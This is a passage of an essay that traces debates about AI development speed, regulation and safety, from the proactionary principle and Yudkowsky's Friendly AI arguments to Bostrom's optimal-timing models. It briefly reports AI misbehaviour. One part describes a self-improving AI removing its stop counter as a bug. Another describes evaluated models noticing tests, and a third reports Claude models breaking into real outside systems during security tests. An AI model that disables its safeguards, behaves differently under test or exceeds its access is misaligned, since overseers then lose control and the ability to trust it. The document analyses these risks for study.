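More later turned his position into a general rule for judging new technologies. In *The Proactionary Principle*, he credited much of it to discussions at the Extropy Institute's 2004 Vital Progress Summit, whose keynote participants included Kurzweil and the ageing researcher Aubrey de Grey. He offered the rule as a replacement for the precautionary principle, which in its stronger forms requires developers to show that a technology is safe before they use it. The rule starts from the value of people's freedom to innovate. According to the wording in Fight Aging!'s *The Proactionary Principle*,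 anyone who proposes a restriction must judge the risks by the available science rather than popular perception, and must count both the harm the restriction would do and the benefits it would prevent. *The Proactionary Principle (March 2008)* criticizes the precautionary principle for its "strong bias toward the status quo".

The rule gives unclear advice about superintelligence. A later version, on More's own site, gives immediate threats priority over distant ones and more certain threats priority over less certain ones. In 2004 both criteria would have put a hostile superintelligence near the bottom of the list. But that version also gives priority to irreversible harm, which would have put a hostile superintelligence near the top. *Knowing and acting* (Holbrook and Briggle, 2013) described the underlying choice as one between fixing problems along the way and resolving them before acting.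 The first approach works only if people survive the first mistake. Yudkowsky doubted they would survive a mistake with AI, so he needed a different argument against delay.

### Yudkowsky on delay and computing power

In June 2001 the Singularity Institute published *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001), a design for a benevolent AI. Yudkowsky assumed that nobody could forcibly constrain a superintelligence, so its designers had to make it want the right things from the start. In 1999 he had thought that keeping an AI sane mostly meant avoiding stupid mistakes. He now devoted more than 200 pages to the problem, and the sixth chapter covered what governments, researchers and donors should do about it.

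The first argument in that chapter, which restates part of the 2000 plan, is that people should tackle AI before nanotechnology. Yudkowsky argued that people can give AI a conscience, unlike nanotechnology, so a Friendly AI working on nanotechnology would gladly help with defences and refuse to design weapons. Success with AI would therefore reduce the danger from nanotechnology more than success with nanotechnology would reduce the danger from AI. This argument compares the benefits of the two successes, but the choice of order also depends on how likely each success is, and Yudkowsky gave no estimate.

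Yudkowsky then made a new argument, in which he pictured the intelligence needed to create an AI as a line far above human ability. The line slowly descends as computers get faster, because raw computing power can make up for a lack of insight. The best AI projects are peaks below the line, and when it touches the highest peak, somebody builds an AI. Making that AI Friendly stays just as hard, because faster computers don't help anyone understand what benevolence requires.

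Yudkowsky argued that the danger would therefore grow with time. Only a genius could build an AI on an ordinary computer of 2001, and a genius would "hopefully" understand Friendliness as well. With much more computing power, any good programmer could do it without understanding Friendliness, and with more still, somebody might do it by accident. Faster computers would also make a hard takeoff possible earlier in an AI's development and make the takeoff itself faster. He concluded that delay would not make Friendliness any easier, and that the best time to create a Friendly AI was shortly after computers became fast enough.

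Yudkowsky was right that waiting does not solve the problem by itself. But his claim that Friendliness stays equally difficult applies only to increases in computing power. A delay would also give researchers more years to work on the theory, which would help if they made progress. He answered that nobody could hold AI back for long while chips kept improving.

The argument also depends on the hope that people clever enough to build the first AI will be careful with it. Yudkowsky listed the intelligence needed to build an AI and the intelligence needed to accept that Friendliness is necessary as separate factors, and he gave no evidence that people with the first would also have the second.

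### Bans, regulators and selective support

Yudkowsky began his objection to relinquishment with Joy's use of the word "we". If humanity were united enough to decide against AI, he wrote, it could more easily decide to end world hunger. At best, he argued, the United States and most other countries would adopt a ban. But computers would keep improving, which would put AI within reach of countries that ignored the ban, then of smaller factions, and finally of "a lone hacker in a basement". He suggested that anyone who thought they could stop the progress of computing should first abolish nuclear weapons, as a test. He did not discuss biological weapons, the example Joy had offered.

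Yudkowsky thought a failed ban would do more harm than no ban. It would prevent researchers from openly sharing ideas about Friendliness, drive projects into secrecy and give the lead to groups less likely to care about safety. In his view, delaying a dangerous technology by a few years made sense only if the delay was worth letting such a group develop it first. This states the trade-off fairly, but he did not estimate how long the delay might be or how much worse the first group to succeed might be. Later supporters of a halt also disputed his premise that a ban would fail, arguing that training a leading model takes so many specialized chips that inspectors could find them.

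He spent about as much space on why people found relinquishment attractive. People who hear of a threat, he wrote, want to run away or do anything that makes them feel in control, when a small change of course would be safer. People who react this way, he argued, do not plan for the possibility that AI will arrive anyway. That may be true of some supporters of a ban, but it is irrelevant to whether a ban would work.

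Yudkowsky also objected to regulation. He thought that what safety there was came from the most advanced projects attracting the best researchers, who were also the most likely to handle Friendliness well. He believed a committee would overrule them in favour of whatever sounded most plausible to its members. Every proposal he had heard was for some "unbreakable" or "nonremovable" feature, usually modelled on Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics. He considered such features useless, because an AI that had stopped wanting to be Friendly would find a way round them, and he expected regulators to mistake the more flexible parts of his own design for loopholes.

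Yudkowsky also doubted that anyone could enforce good rules. The Foresight Institute's guidelines for nanotechnology recommended that self-copying devices encrypt their blueprints, so that any copying error would scramble them. An inspector can check that fairly easily, but can't check whether programmers have been honest with themselves about their reasons for a design decision. Yudkowsky compared a Friendliness law to a law requiring programmers to write modular code (code in well-separated parts). Programmers who understood the idea would do so anyway, and the rest would write code that only looked modular.

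He allowed that a review board could improve a leading project if there were so many that at least one was less competent than the board. But he expected the trouble the board caused the other projects to outweigh this benefit. He preferred informal pressure from people free to judge each project for themselves, aided by lists of design features, test problems and performance measures. Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist who soon joined the argument on SL4, thought governments had to regulate AI.

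Yudkowsky instead recommended "selective support", which meant changing the order in which technologies arrive by speeding up the one you prefer. He argued that a ban achieves nothing until its supporters have enough political power to pass and enforce it, while each person who supports a project helps a little from the start. The Singularity Institute was already following this policy. It had launched a Friendly AI project and was trying to persuade other projects to take Friendliness seriously, as well as spreading his paper. He named support for the institute, which employed him, as one of the most effective ways for readers to help.

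He did not discuss the risk that selectively supporting a safe version of a technology could make the whole technology arrive sooner, because others can use the discoveries and the excitement attracts money. Support for Friendly AI improves the order of development only if it speeds up the Friendly part more than the rest.

### Controlled ascent

An AI might become able to improve itself explosively before anyone had finished making it Friendly. When this becomes possible depends on computing power and on how well the AI rewrites its own code, not on how much it has learned about Friendliness. Yudkowsky therefore wanted the AI to pause or slow its self-improvement while the programmers caught up, which he called a controlled ascent.

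He proposed a counter for a primitive AI. In his example, the program normally makes 1,000 improvements to itself a day, such as new rules of thumb or better settings, and the programmers regularly press a button to confirm that everything looks all right. If 50,000 improvements accumulate without confirmation, the program stops trying to improve itself and calls the programmers. At 51,000 it saves its state and shuts down. The program checks the count after every improvement because in an hour a fast machine "could conceivably go a very, very long way".

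Yudkowsky called this a makeshift safeguard, but recommended it for every self-improving system because it took so little effort to add. But a count would miss a takeoff in which the improvements became better instead of more numerous, and a more mature AI might notice the mechanism and remove it as a bug. To get such an AI to stop, the programmers would have to teach it that too much self-improvement without outside guidance might make it unfriendly, so that the AI itself would consider further improvement undesirable. Even then, he wrote, he would be "dreadfully, dreadfully nervous".

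AI companies now face a version of the measuring problem. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has an early-warning threshold for AI that automates AI research. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the risk of catastrophe from the models of July 2026 was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. A simple count of improvements leaves less room for doubt, but only because it ignores how much each one matters.

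Yudkowsky wanted a controlled ascent to be faster when other projects were closer behind. A team with a six-month lead cannot spend a year on checks without being overtaken, perhaps by people who do no checks at all. The ascent therefore had to take little time compared with the usual differences in speed between projects. This makes sense for a team that is more careful than its rivals, but if every team reasons this way, they all check least when the race is closest. Researchers later studied this problem with formal models.

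### "Hold the horses"

Six weeks before he published *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky defended its policy on the Extropians list against Eugen Leitl. Leitl expected AIs shaped by evolution to be powerful, fast-growing and indifferent to people. He thought that Joy was "right on the money" and that any non-negligible chance of AI destroying the world made it a monumentally bad idea. He was less attached to a permanent ban, writing, "Relinquishment, shmerlinquishment, just hold the horses until we're ready."

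Yudkowsky (2001), in *Keeping AI at bay*, replied that nobody could eliminate every existential risk, Bostrom's term for a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. People could only try to make the total risk as small as possible. Those who could not tolerate any such risk, he wrote, would prefer a 1% chance of no risk and a 99% chance of a 60% risk to a certain 20% risk. The first option is much worse:

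0.01 × 0% + 0.99 × 60% = 59.4%

He was describing Joy's policy. The 1% is the chance that relinquishment succeeds, and the 60% is the risk if it fails and rogue groups develop AI or nanotechnology in secret. The 20% is the risk of going ahead, so on these numbers slowing down almost triples the danger. The example shows what is wrong with treating every existential risk as equally unacceptable.

It doesn't show that slowing down is a mistake, because the result depends on the numbers. Let *p* be the chance that slowing down works. The average risk is then (1 − *p*) × 60%, which is less than 20% when *p* is more than two thirds. Yudkowsky gave no reason for choosing 1%. In *Creating Friendly AI* he used the same argument with different numbers, and the threshold moved:

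| Version | Chance that slowing down works | Risk if it fails | Average risk | Better than a certain 20% if it works more than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2001 | 1% | 60% | 59.4% | 67% of the time |
| June 2001 | 5% | 90% | 85.5% | 78% of the time |

The risk after a failed attempt matters just as much. If failure leaves the risk at 20%, as before, then even a 1% chance of success lowers the average risk to 19.8%, so trying to slow down is slightly better. Yudkowsky's case therefore needed two claims, that slowing down would almost certainly fail and that failure would make things much worse. He argued for both qualitatively, but mainly with a permanent, worldwide ban in mind.

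Leitl had asked for something more modest, a wait until people were ready. Such a delay could be worthwhile without removing all the risk. If it has an 80% chance of cutting the risk to 5%, and otherwise leaves a risk of 60%, the average risk is 16%, still better than 20%. If it works only half the time, the average is 32.5%. The odds depend on how much safety work people could do in the extra years and how many groups would ignore the delay. Neither Leitl nor Yudkowsky estimated either. Yudkowsky told Leitl that a delay was too much to ask "unless you explain why slowing down decreases risk" in as much detail as he had explained the opposite.

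### How much work safety takes

Yudkowsky could recommend both speed and safety because he thought safety would take little extra work. He predicted in *Creating Friendly AI* that even a project racing for the Singularity would spend at most a tenth as many programmer-hours on Friendliness as on the rest of the AI. He thought Friendliness might take deep understanding, but that there was not "that much to be done" once somebody had it. A careless project would then gain little speed by leaving Friendliness out, and differences in funding and talent would matter far more.

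Nobody has built an AI to Yudkowsky's design, so the prediction has never been tested directly. The nearest evidence comes from companies that build AI by other methods. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes how the company tracks its use of computing power. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*, safety work took about 6% of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research and development between 13 and 20 July 2026. That is about one part safety to sixteen parts everything else, well within Yudkowsky's limit, although computing power is not the same as programmers' time.

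Other safety measures require more resources. *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, paused some of its most advanced training in August 2026 and said that new safety monitoring increased its use of computing power by about 20%. Yudkowsky's estimate did not cover monitoring systems as they run. The added expense may still be small compared with the differences in funding between companies, as he expected, but pausing training also delays development.

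These figures measure what companies spend, but his prediction was about how much is enough, and there the evidence is against him. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argued over more than sixty pages that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models, meaning models with goals their makers did not intend, was low. It listed several limitations, including the possibility that models notice tests more often than the company believes. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed the argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and less because of safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". If they are right, the safety work done so far would not be enough for a much more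 capable system.

The review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed it but did not remove anything. The review is close to the informal pressure that Yudkowsky preferred to regulation, since METR can publish a judgement but cannot make a company act on it.

Checking what models have done can also be a large job. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation, but a mistake had connected them to the internet. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three of the cases. The fourth was in a set of transcripts it had missed. It then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that might have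 involved internet access, and found nothing else as serious.

*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) gives another reason to doubt that a small effort is enough. In its economic model, a company diverts computing power from its customers to safety research, most of it early on. In the main version, this cuts the chance of a catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the risk starts lower. The best alternative Gan tested was less than about one percentage point better. These figures depend on Gan's assumptions about how quickly safety research produces results, which nobody has been able to measure.

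Yudkowsky's main estimate assumed that programmers would design an AI piece by piece, but he had made an exception. If computing power became so plentiful that people could evolve an AI by automated trial and selection, he wrote, Friendliness would be harder and could take up most of the programmers' effort. A project that skipped Friendliness would then finish first, and humanity might survive if there were ten leading projects, "but not a hundred". This exception fits modern AI better than his main estimate does. Companies do not quite evolve their models, but they train them automatically on enormous amounts of data, and their engineers understand only part of the result.

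## Nick Bostrom's essays on risk, order and delay

After Yudkowsky and Leitl argued over delay in 2001, Nick Bostrom spent much of the next 25 years studying which risks matter most, in what order technologies should arrive, and how long a delay is worth accepting for safety. His answer to the last question was millions of years in 2003 but usually a few months or years in 2026, mainly because he first counted everyone who might ever live and later counted only people already alive.

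### Existential risk and the order of technologies

In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) sorted dangers by how many people they affect and how badly. A car theft harms one person, who recovers. Genocide destroys a whole people, while a thinner ozone layer affects everybody but is survivable. Bostrom used "existential risk" only for dangers that are both global and terminal, in which a bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". People cannot learn to manage these risks by trial and error because nobody gets a second attempt after such a disaster.

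The second half of the definition covers futures in which people survive. Bostrom hoped that humanity would develop into something with much greater abilities and longer lives, and he counted it as an existential disaster if that never happened. One of his examples was "technological arrest", a permanent halt to progress, which the definition treats as a catastrophe even if the halt works perfectly. People who do not share the transhumanist hope behind the definition have little reason to agree that such a halt would be a catastrophe.

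Much of the material came from the lists and the people around them. Bostrom presented an early version at a Foresight Institute gathering in April 2001. He thanked Hanson, Gubrud and Brian Atkins, a co-founder of the Singularity Institute, for comments, and Joy for discussions. He cited Gubrud's argument about nanotechnological arms races and Yudkowsky on superintelligences with badly chosen goals. In Bostrom's own example, someone asks a machine to solve a mathematical problem, and it kills that person by turning the solar system into a calculating device.

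Bostrom's contribution was to put these dangers in one framework with nuclear war, asteroids and engineered viruses, and rank them. He thought deliberate misuse of nanotechnology was the most likely cause of sudden extinction, and ranked badly programmed superintelligence fourth. In his subjective opinion, it would be a mistake to put the total chance of an existential disaster below 25%.

Like Yudkowsky, Bostrom doubted that governments could ban a technology with large commercial potential. An imperfect ban may be good enough for chemicals that destroy ozone, but a single breach could be fatal for self-copying machines that could eat the biosphere. He thought people could still influence how fast each technology developed, and perhaps the order. He therefore recommended "differential technological development", slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially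 those that protect against the others. For example, vaccines should come before biological weapons, and defences against nanomachines before the machines themselves. Yudkowsky's "selective support" relied only on speeding things up. Donors later used Bostrom's principle to decide what to fund.

Bostrom was also more willing to endorse force. He wrote that if a laboratory built a general-purpose assembler before anyone had a defence against it, countries would have to restrict its use for a time, monitor one another and, as a last resort, attack any state that refused to take part. He did not propose similar measures for superintelligence.

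Bostrom wanted superintelligence early, before nanotechnology. He argued that people would have to face its dangers eventually, and that it would help with other dangers. It could advise on policy, and it would shorten the dangerous period between the first destructive nanomachines and adequate defences. As Yudkowsky had also argued, nanotechnology would do much less to reduce the dangers of superintelligence. Bostrom allowed one main exception. If it was important to reach superintelligence by uploading human minds, nanotechnology might have to come first, because it would make uploading much easier.

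This is Yudkowsky's ordering argument without the deadline. Bostrom gave no figures, but it is easy to put into numbers. Suppose nanotechnology carries a 20% risk of extinction if people face it alone, and 2% if a friendly superintelligence helps them. Suppose also that creating superintelligence carries a 30% risk whenever it happens. The chance of surviving both is then:

- nanotechnology first: 0.80 × 0.70 = 56%
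- superintelligence first: 0.70 × 0.98 = 69%

The calculation doesn't use dates, so the failure of the forecasts that Yudkowsky relied on doesn't affect it. But it assumes that superintelligence is equally dangerous whether it arrives early or late. If hurrying left people less prepared and raised that risk from 30% to 45%, the second figure would drop to 54%, and it would be slightly better to let nanotechnology come first.

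### Ten million years for one percentage point

Bostrom had suggested, as a rule of thumb, maximizing the chance of avoiding existential disaster. *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003), published in the philosophy journal *Utilitas*, gives the utilitarian argument for this rule, though it begins as an argument for haste.

In Bostrom's calculation, the local supercluster of galaxies contains roughly 10¹³ stars. With advanced nanotechnology, the energy of each star could run about 10⁴² computing operations a second, and a human brain performs perhaps 10¹⁷. Multiplying the first two numbers and dividing by the third gives 10³⁸ simulated people at a time. If each lives for a century, every century of delay in colonizing the supercluster loses 10³⁸ possible lives, or about 10²⁹ a second. For readers who doubt that a computer could contain people, Bostrom also calculated the loss with ten billion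 biological humans around each star, which is still more than ten trillion lives a second.

Bostrom argued that a utilitarian, who wants as much total well-being as possible, should put reducing existential risk ahead of speed and make it priority "number one, two, three and four". Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades wastes a tiny share of the time available, whereas extinction wastes all of it. If a civilization could use the supercluster for a billion years, raising its chance of survival by one percentage point would be worth ten million years of that time. By the same arithmetic, a ten-year delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk of extinction by more than one in a hundred million.

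*Astronomical Waste* gives utilitarians a goal but doesn't settle how fast to develop AI. By its reasoning, a delay is valuable only if it makes survival more likely, and in 2000 Yudkowsky believed that delaying AI would let a nanowar happen first. Someone who shared that belief could have accepted every number in the paper and still supported the plan to reach the Singularity by 2010.

Some readers found the essay persuasive. In a Bayesian Investor Blog post also called *Astronomical Waste*, Peter (2007) agreed that anyone whose ethics are not completely selfish or very parochial should give mainly to prevent extinction. Nobody knows whether people can colonize other stars, but this uncertainty weakens the first step of the argument more than the second, which depends on how long civilization could last and hardly at all on its size. If people stayed on Earth and lasted another million years,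 cutting the risk by one percentage point would still be worth a delay of about 10,000 years.

Others worried about what such large numbers might be used to justify. In 2013 Bostrom estimated that cutting existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point was worth at least a hundred million human lives. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, recalls writing in a 2016 book that he was "extremely uneasy" at the prospect of politicians taking this literally. If such a small change in risk outweighs a hundred million lives, almost any sacrifice of living people seems acceptable, and nobody can measure changes that small.

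The essay ends with utilitarians who hold a "person-affecting" view, which means they care only about people who exist now or will exist anyway. For them, extinction is bad because it cuts lives short, not because it prevents future people from being born. Bostrom first supposed that nobody now alive would see the benefits of colonization. Extinction would then take about 40 years of life from each of six billion people, a disaster comparable with world poverty or disease. But he thought there was at least a 1% chance that some of them would live long enough to benefit, thanks to a Singularity or a cure for ageing, and could then live for perhaps billions of years. A person-affecting utilitarian should therefore weigh the risk of extinction against the risk of dying of old age first, and care much more about speed. Bostrom first calculated this balance in 2026.

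### Risks that build up and risks run once

In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom distinguished state risks from transition risks. State risks come from remaining in a certain condition, and they build up over time. A world with a 0.1% risk of destruction each year has nearly a 10% chance of destruction within a century. Transition risks come from making a change, such as creating the first superintelligence. People face them once, and their size depends mostly on how well people have prepared. People therefore have reason to hurry through a period of state risk, but to prepare before making a risky transition.

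Bostrom (2026) explains in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that a simple model Binder published in 2021 combines the risk of the transition to superintelligence with the background risk of waiting for it. In this model, the best time to make the transition is when another year of preparation would raise the chance of surviving it by the same proportion as that year's background risk would lower the chance of reaching it.

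If a transition carries a 10% risk that falls by 5% of its value each year, and a successful transition ends a background risk of 0.1% a year, the chance of survival is highest after waiting about 32 years. By then the transition risk is under 2%, and the total chance of survival is 95%, compared with 90% for going ahead immediately.

An individual's background risk is much higher than humanity's, because everybody ages. Someone with 40 years left to live has roughly a 2.5% chance of dying each year. If superintelligence would greatly extend that person's life, they would have no selfish reason to wait, even with the same transition risk.

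### Counting only people now alive

Bostrom wrote *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* partly in answer to a 2025 book in which Yudkowsky and Nate Soares called for a worldwide ban on advanced AI. The following February, the economics blog Marginal Revolution brought the abstract to a wider audience in a post, *Optimal timing for superintelligence* (2026). Some writers had compared developing superintelligence to Russian roulette. Bostrom preferred to compare it to risky surgery for a fatal condition, since about 170,000 people die every day. He had earlier suggested, in a footnote to *Existential Risks*, that if a good future had to include many of the people now alive, the daily death toll was already part of a possible existential disaster.

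The simplest calculation compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. Without it, people now alive have about 40 years left on average, which is roughly global life expectancy minus the median age. With it, Bostrom assumed that medicine could hold everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. Life expectancy would then be about 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that the launch kills everybody, launching raises life expectancy when:

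(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

This is true for any *x* below about 97%. If superintelligence gave people only 20 extra years, the threshold would drop to 33%, or to 67% if life also became twice as good.

A choice between now and never leaves out the most important option, which is to wait and make the launch safer. In Bostrom's timing model, the yearly death rate is *m₀* = 1/40 before the launch and *m₁* = 1/1,400 after a successful one. The chance of catastrophe starts at *p₀* and falls by a fixed percentage each year as safety research advances. With *r* as the continuous rate of that decline, the risk after *t* years is *p₀*e^(−*rt*), and a person's expected remaining life is:

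E(*t*) = (1 − e^(−*m₀t*)) / *m₀* + e^(−*m₀t*) × (1 − *p₀*e^(−*rt*)) / *m₁*

The first term is the time people can expect to live before the launch. The second is the 1,400 years afterwards, multiplied by the chance of living to see the launch and the chance that it succeeds. Expected life is longest if the launch happens as soon as the risk has fallen to (*m₀* − *m₁*) / (*m₀* + *r*). When safety improves faster, it is worth waiting for a lower risk.

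| Yearly fall in risk | Launch when risk reaches | Wait if risk starts at 20% | Starts at 50% | Starts at 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 93% | none | none | 16.9 years |
| 1% | 69% | none | none | 31.4 years |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 2.0 years |

The figure of 31.4 years in this table is a correction of the 14.3 years in Bostrom's. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* found the error after rebuilding the model, and the formula confirms the correction.

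The longest waits come when safety progress is slow but not negligible. If the risk falls by 90% a year, almost all of it is gone after two years. If it falls by 0.1% a year, people would die of old age waiting for a trivial improvement. At rates in between, each year of waiting reduces the risk enough to justify another, so the total wait becomes long.

In the model, launching can also be the best choice when the risk is very high. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 1% a year, the best policy is to launch at once. This result depends heavily on the other assumptions. When Bostrom discounted future years by 3% annually, the best wait became 29 years. When he also assumed that life after the launch would be twice as good, it fell back to zero, and when he added an ordinary aversion to gambling with one's life, it rose to 4.4 years. Bostrom concluded that such changes leave the overall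 pattern intact, which is fair when safety progress is fast, because the waits barely change, but not when it is slow.

### Hurrying first and pausing later

Bostrom then divided the time before AGI's launch into two phases. In the first, nobody can build AGI yet, and researchers have to study weaker systems. In the second, AGI exists but its developers have not released it widely. He expected safety to improve fastest at the start of the second phase, because researchers could test the real system and use it in their work.

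In one of Bostrom's scenarios, AGI is five years away, and the risk falls by 5% a year until it arrives. The risk then falls at a yearly rate of 70% for about four months, 25% for the next year and 5% for the five years after that. If the risk is 50% today, the best pause after AGI arrives is 1.3 years, just long enough to cover the two periods of fastest decline. If people could also speed up the phase before AGI, the best policy would be to reach AGI immediately and pause for the same 1.3 years. Bostrom summed this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

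On his figures, skipping the first five years would raise the risk at launch from 20% to about 26%, but people now alive would avoid five years of ordinary deaths. By the arithmetic in *Astronomical Waste*, avoiding those six percentage points of risk would be worth a delay of 60 million years.

The advice depends on a burst of progress after AGI arrives, which Bostrom assumed and did not measure. It also depends on somebody being able to pause at that point, and he considered three ways to do so. The leading developer could use up its lead, which he thought had the fewest side effects, but he noted that leads in 2026 were only a few months, much shorter than 1.3 years. If every developer has hurried, the lead may be even shorter, a problem Bostrom had helped to model years before. A government could also impose a moratorium, or several could agree on one. Either could last longer, but he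 feared that it would push the work into military projects or less careful countries, or become permanent.

He also pointed out that a fixed pause is crude when nobody knows how dangerous a system is. In another version of the model, developers test the system repeatedly, launching sooner if it passes and waiting if it fails. With the same five-year scenario and no prior idea of the risk, testing lengthened the average pause from 1.3 to 3.2 years and reduced the average risk at launch from 20% to 17%. Testing helps only if the people in charge let the results change their plans.

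Bostrom wrote that the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. He had planned to repeat it for future generations, but left that for later work and told LessWrong readers he might never do it.

### Objections to whose interests count

Häggström wrote that the paper shocked people who knew Bostrom as a leading advocate of reducing existential risk. Bostrom had already written in the 2003 essay that people who count only existing lives should emphasize speed, so the paper's conclusion was less of a reversal than it seemed. The critics mostly objected to counting only existing lives.

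Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, objected that living people want more than long and pleasant lives. They also want their children to be happy and the world not to end, and some want to live in a world they understand. Bostrom agreed that people have such preferences. He had considered concern for relatives in the paper and thought it roughly cancelled out, because some people would delay for their grandchildren's sake and others would hurry for their parents'. That argument doesn't cover the wish for humanity to continue, which he said belonged in the analysis he had postponed.

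Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, said it was "deeply sociopathic" to give extinction no weight beyond the deaths it causes. He argued that, on this view, every earlier generation should have gambled humanity's future on a slim chance of immortality. The simple model does imply this, since a 3% chance of 1,400 years is worth 42 years, slightly more than the 40 years people already have. Bostrom replied that he did not endorse the view as a complete ethics. He thought of it as one voice in a "moral parliament", an imaginary assembly in which different ethical theories each get a share of the votes. He added that governments behave more as if they cared about current citizens than about everyone who might ever live.

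Another commenter supported him by citing falling birth rates and a survey by Schubert and colleagues, in which people asked in the plainest way did not find human extinction uniquely bad. Habryka answered that caring less about future people is very different from not caring whether there are any. That seems right, and the difference greatly affects the results. The commenter who found the error in Bostrom's table also calculated what would happen if people gave up 10% of their life expectancy for future generations. With a starting risk of 20% that falls by 10% a year, the wait grows from eight months to 11 years. People would still expect to live about 1,000 years, and the risk at launch would drop from 19% to about 6%.

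Häggström also argued that nobody should take such a risk without the informed consent of at least a solid majority of the world's population, an objection that changing the model would not resolve. He complained that Bostrom did not mention consent. Bostrom told Kulveit that one can work out the consequences of a choice without deciding who should make it. But consent matters more here than in ordinary surgery, because one launch would put everybody at risk, including those who had refused.

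### Objections to the inputs

Several people thought the 1,400-year life expectancy in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* was arbitrary. One comment in a later copy of the thread on the paper suggested that a million or a billion years would be just as reasonable and would make the model favour an immediate launch in all but extreme cases. This is wrong for the basic timing model, where an almost unlimited lifespan shortens the best wait only from 9.4 to 9.1 years if the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year. Reducing the benefit has a much larger effect. If a successful launch raised life expectancy from 40 to only 60 years, the best wait with a starting risk of 20% and the same rate of progress would grow from eight months to nearly 11 years.

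Others questioned the assumption that everyone would get the longer life. Bostrom allows in his footnotes that the risk can stand for the share of the population that dies. One reader pointed out that, under the model, it would then be better to kill 97% of people and let the remaining 3% live for 1,400 years, because the average comes out slightly higher. Most people would find that monstrous, even though everyone in the example is already alive.

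The calculation also treats death as the worst possible outcome. A commenter argued that an AI controlled by a few powerful people might keep everyone else in permanent servitude. If every failed launch led to 1,400 years of life as bad as life after a successful launch would be good, the highest acceptable risk would fall from 97% to 49%.

Some readers objected that people might live much longer without superintelligence, through ordinary medicine or by preserving their brains for later revival. Bostrom had tested a case in which death rates fall without superintelligence to the level he expected after a successful launch. With AGI five years away and a 50% risk, the best pause grew from 1.3 to 6.3 years. He did not estimate how likely such a breakthrough was, and one critic thought this was a serious omission in an argument about saving lives. Bostrom answered that progress against ageing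 had been slow, but that AI short of superintelligence might speed it up. He considered this another reason to pause late, if at all.

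## Gradual development and regulation: Hibbard, Goertzel and the SL4 list

Bostrom's advice to reach AGI quickly and then pause depends on people having time to study a working system before it becomes too powerful to stop. Members of the lists had disagreed since 2000 about whether there would be time. Hal Finney, Bill Hibbard and Ben Goertzel all wanted safe AI but expected it to develop slowly enough for people to direct, regulate or learn from it. Yudkowsky thought safety plans also had to work if development was fast.

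### Finney's stages

On 5 September 2000, in an Extropians thread about why an AI would want to be friendly, Finney questioned the idea of a machine that chooses its own goals. He wrote that the machine would go from being "a smart coding aid" to being as smart as a very dumb person who might be good at programming, then an ordinary person, then a genius, before it became superintelligent. People would have to direct it in the early stages, he argued, because it could no more choose its own goals than could Eurisko or Cyc, two AI programs that Douglas Lenat had started years earlier.

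Finney did not expect this ability to appear by itself later. Designers have to decide how a program divides its resources between tasks. Choosing a goal also requires a way of ranking goals, which is itself a kind of goal, so he compared it to proving one's own axioms. He could not see what designers would replace their own instructions with once they decided to switch them off.

Yudkowsky replied a quarter of an hour later. He agreed that people would have to direct early systems, and asked why there was a problem if a machine could not choose its goals from nothing. His only reservation, in brackets, was "Assuming that none of the phases named skip by too fast." In a hard takeoff, people might never get the chance to correct the coding aid's mistakes.

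In October 2000 Yudkowsky reported that Goertzel, then at Webmind, also seemed to imagine a Friendly AI that became more intelligent gradually and still worked within a human economy. Yudkowsky hoped to persuade him that a very rapid rise was more likely, or at least that it made sense to "overdesign" for one. The second position was easier to defend, since a builder can prepare for a rapid rise without thinking it likely. The two were on good terms, and *Creating Friendly AI* quotes Goertzel's judgment that it was the most intelligent writing about AI he had read in years.

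### Hibbard's case for regulation

Hibbard, who worked at the University of Wisconsin, also expected slow development, and concluded that governments should control it. In *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI* (2003), which he sent to SL4 and the AGI list that May, he accused the Singularity Institute of ignoring politics. Yudkowsky had rejected regulation and relied on the best researchers to handle safety well. Hibbard answered that the researchers' employers would make the decisions. He expected the most powerful AIs to run on "$5,000,000,000 computers" owned by corporations and governments, which would give the AIs their owners' values, namely profit or political and military power. The dangerous ones would be able to form close personal relations with huge numbers of people. He thought only a strong public movement, working through elected governments, could force the owners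 to protect everyone's interests.

He also complained that the institute's guidelines did not rigorously define words such as "valid" and "good", so a company could interpret them to suit itself.

Yudkowsky replied that few people want to destroy the world on purpose, and that the danger was that somebody would do it by accident. He argued that a company that tried to build a superintelligence devoted to profit would not get what it thought it had asked for, so people fighting over an AI's values were "simply fighting over who gets to commit suicide". Anyone who understood the subject well enough to give an AI chosen values could also, he thought, give it fair ones. He found it hard to believe that such a person would want anything "so small and mean" as personal gain.

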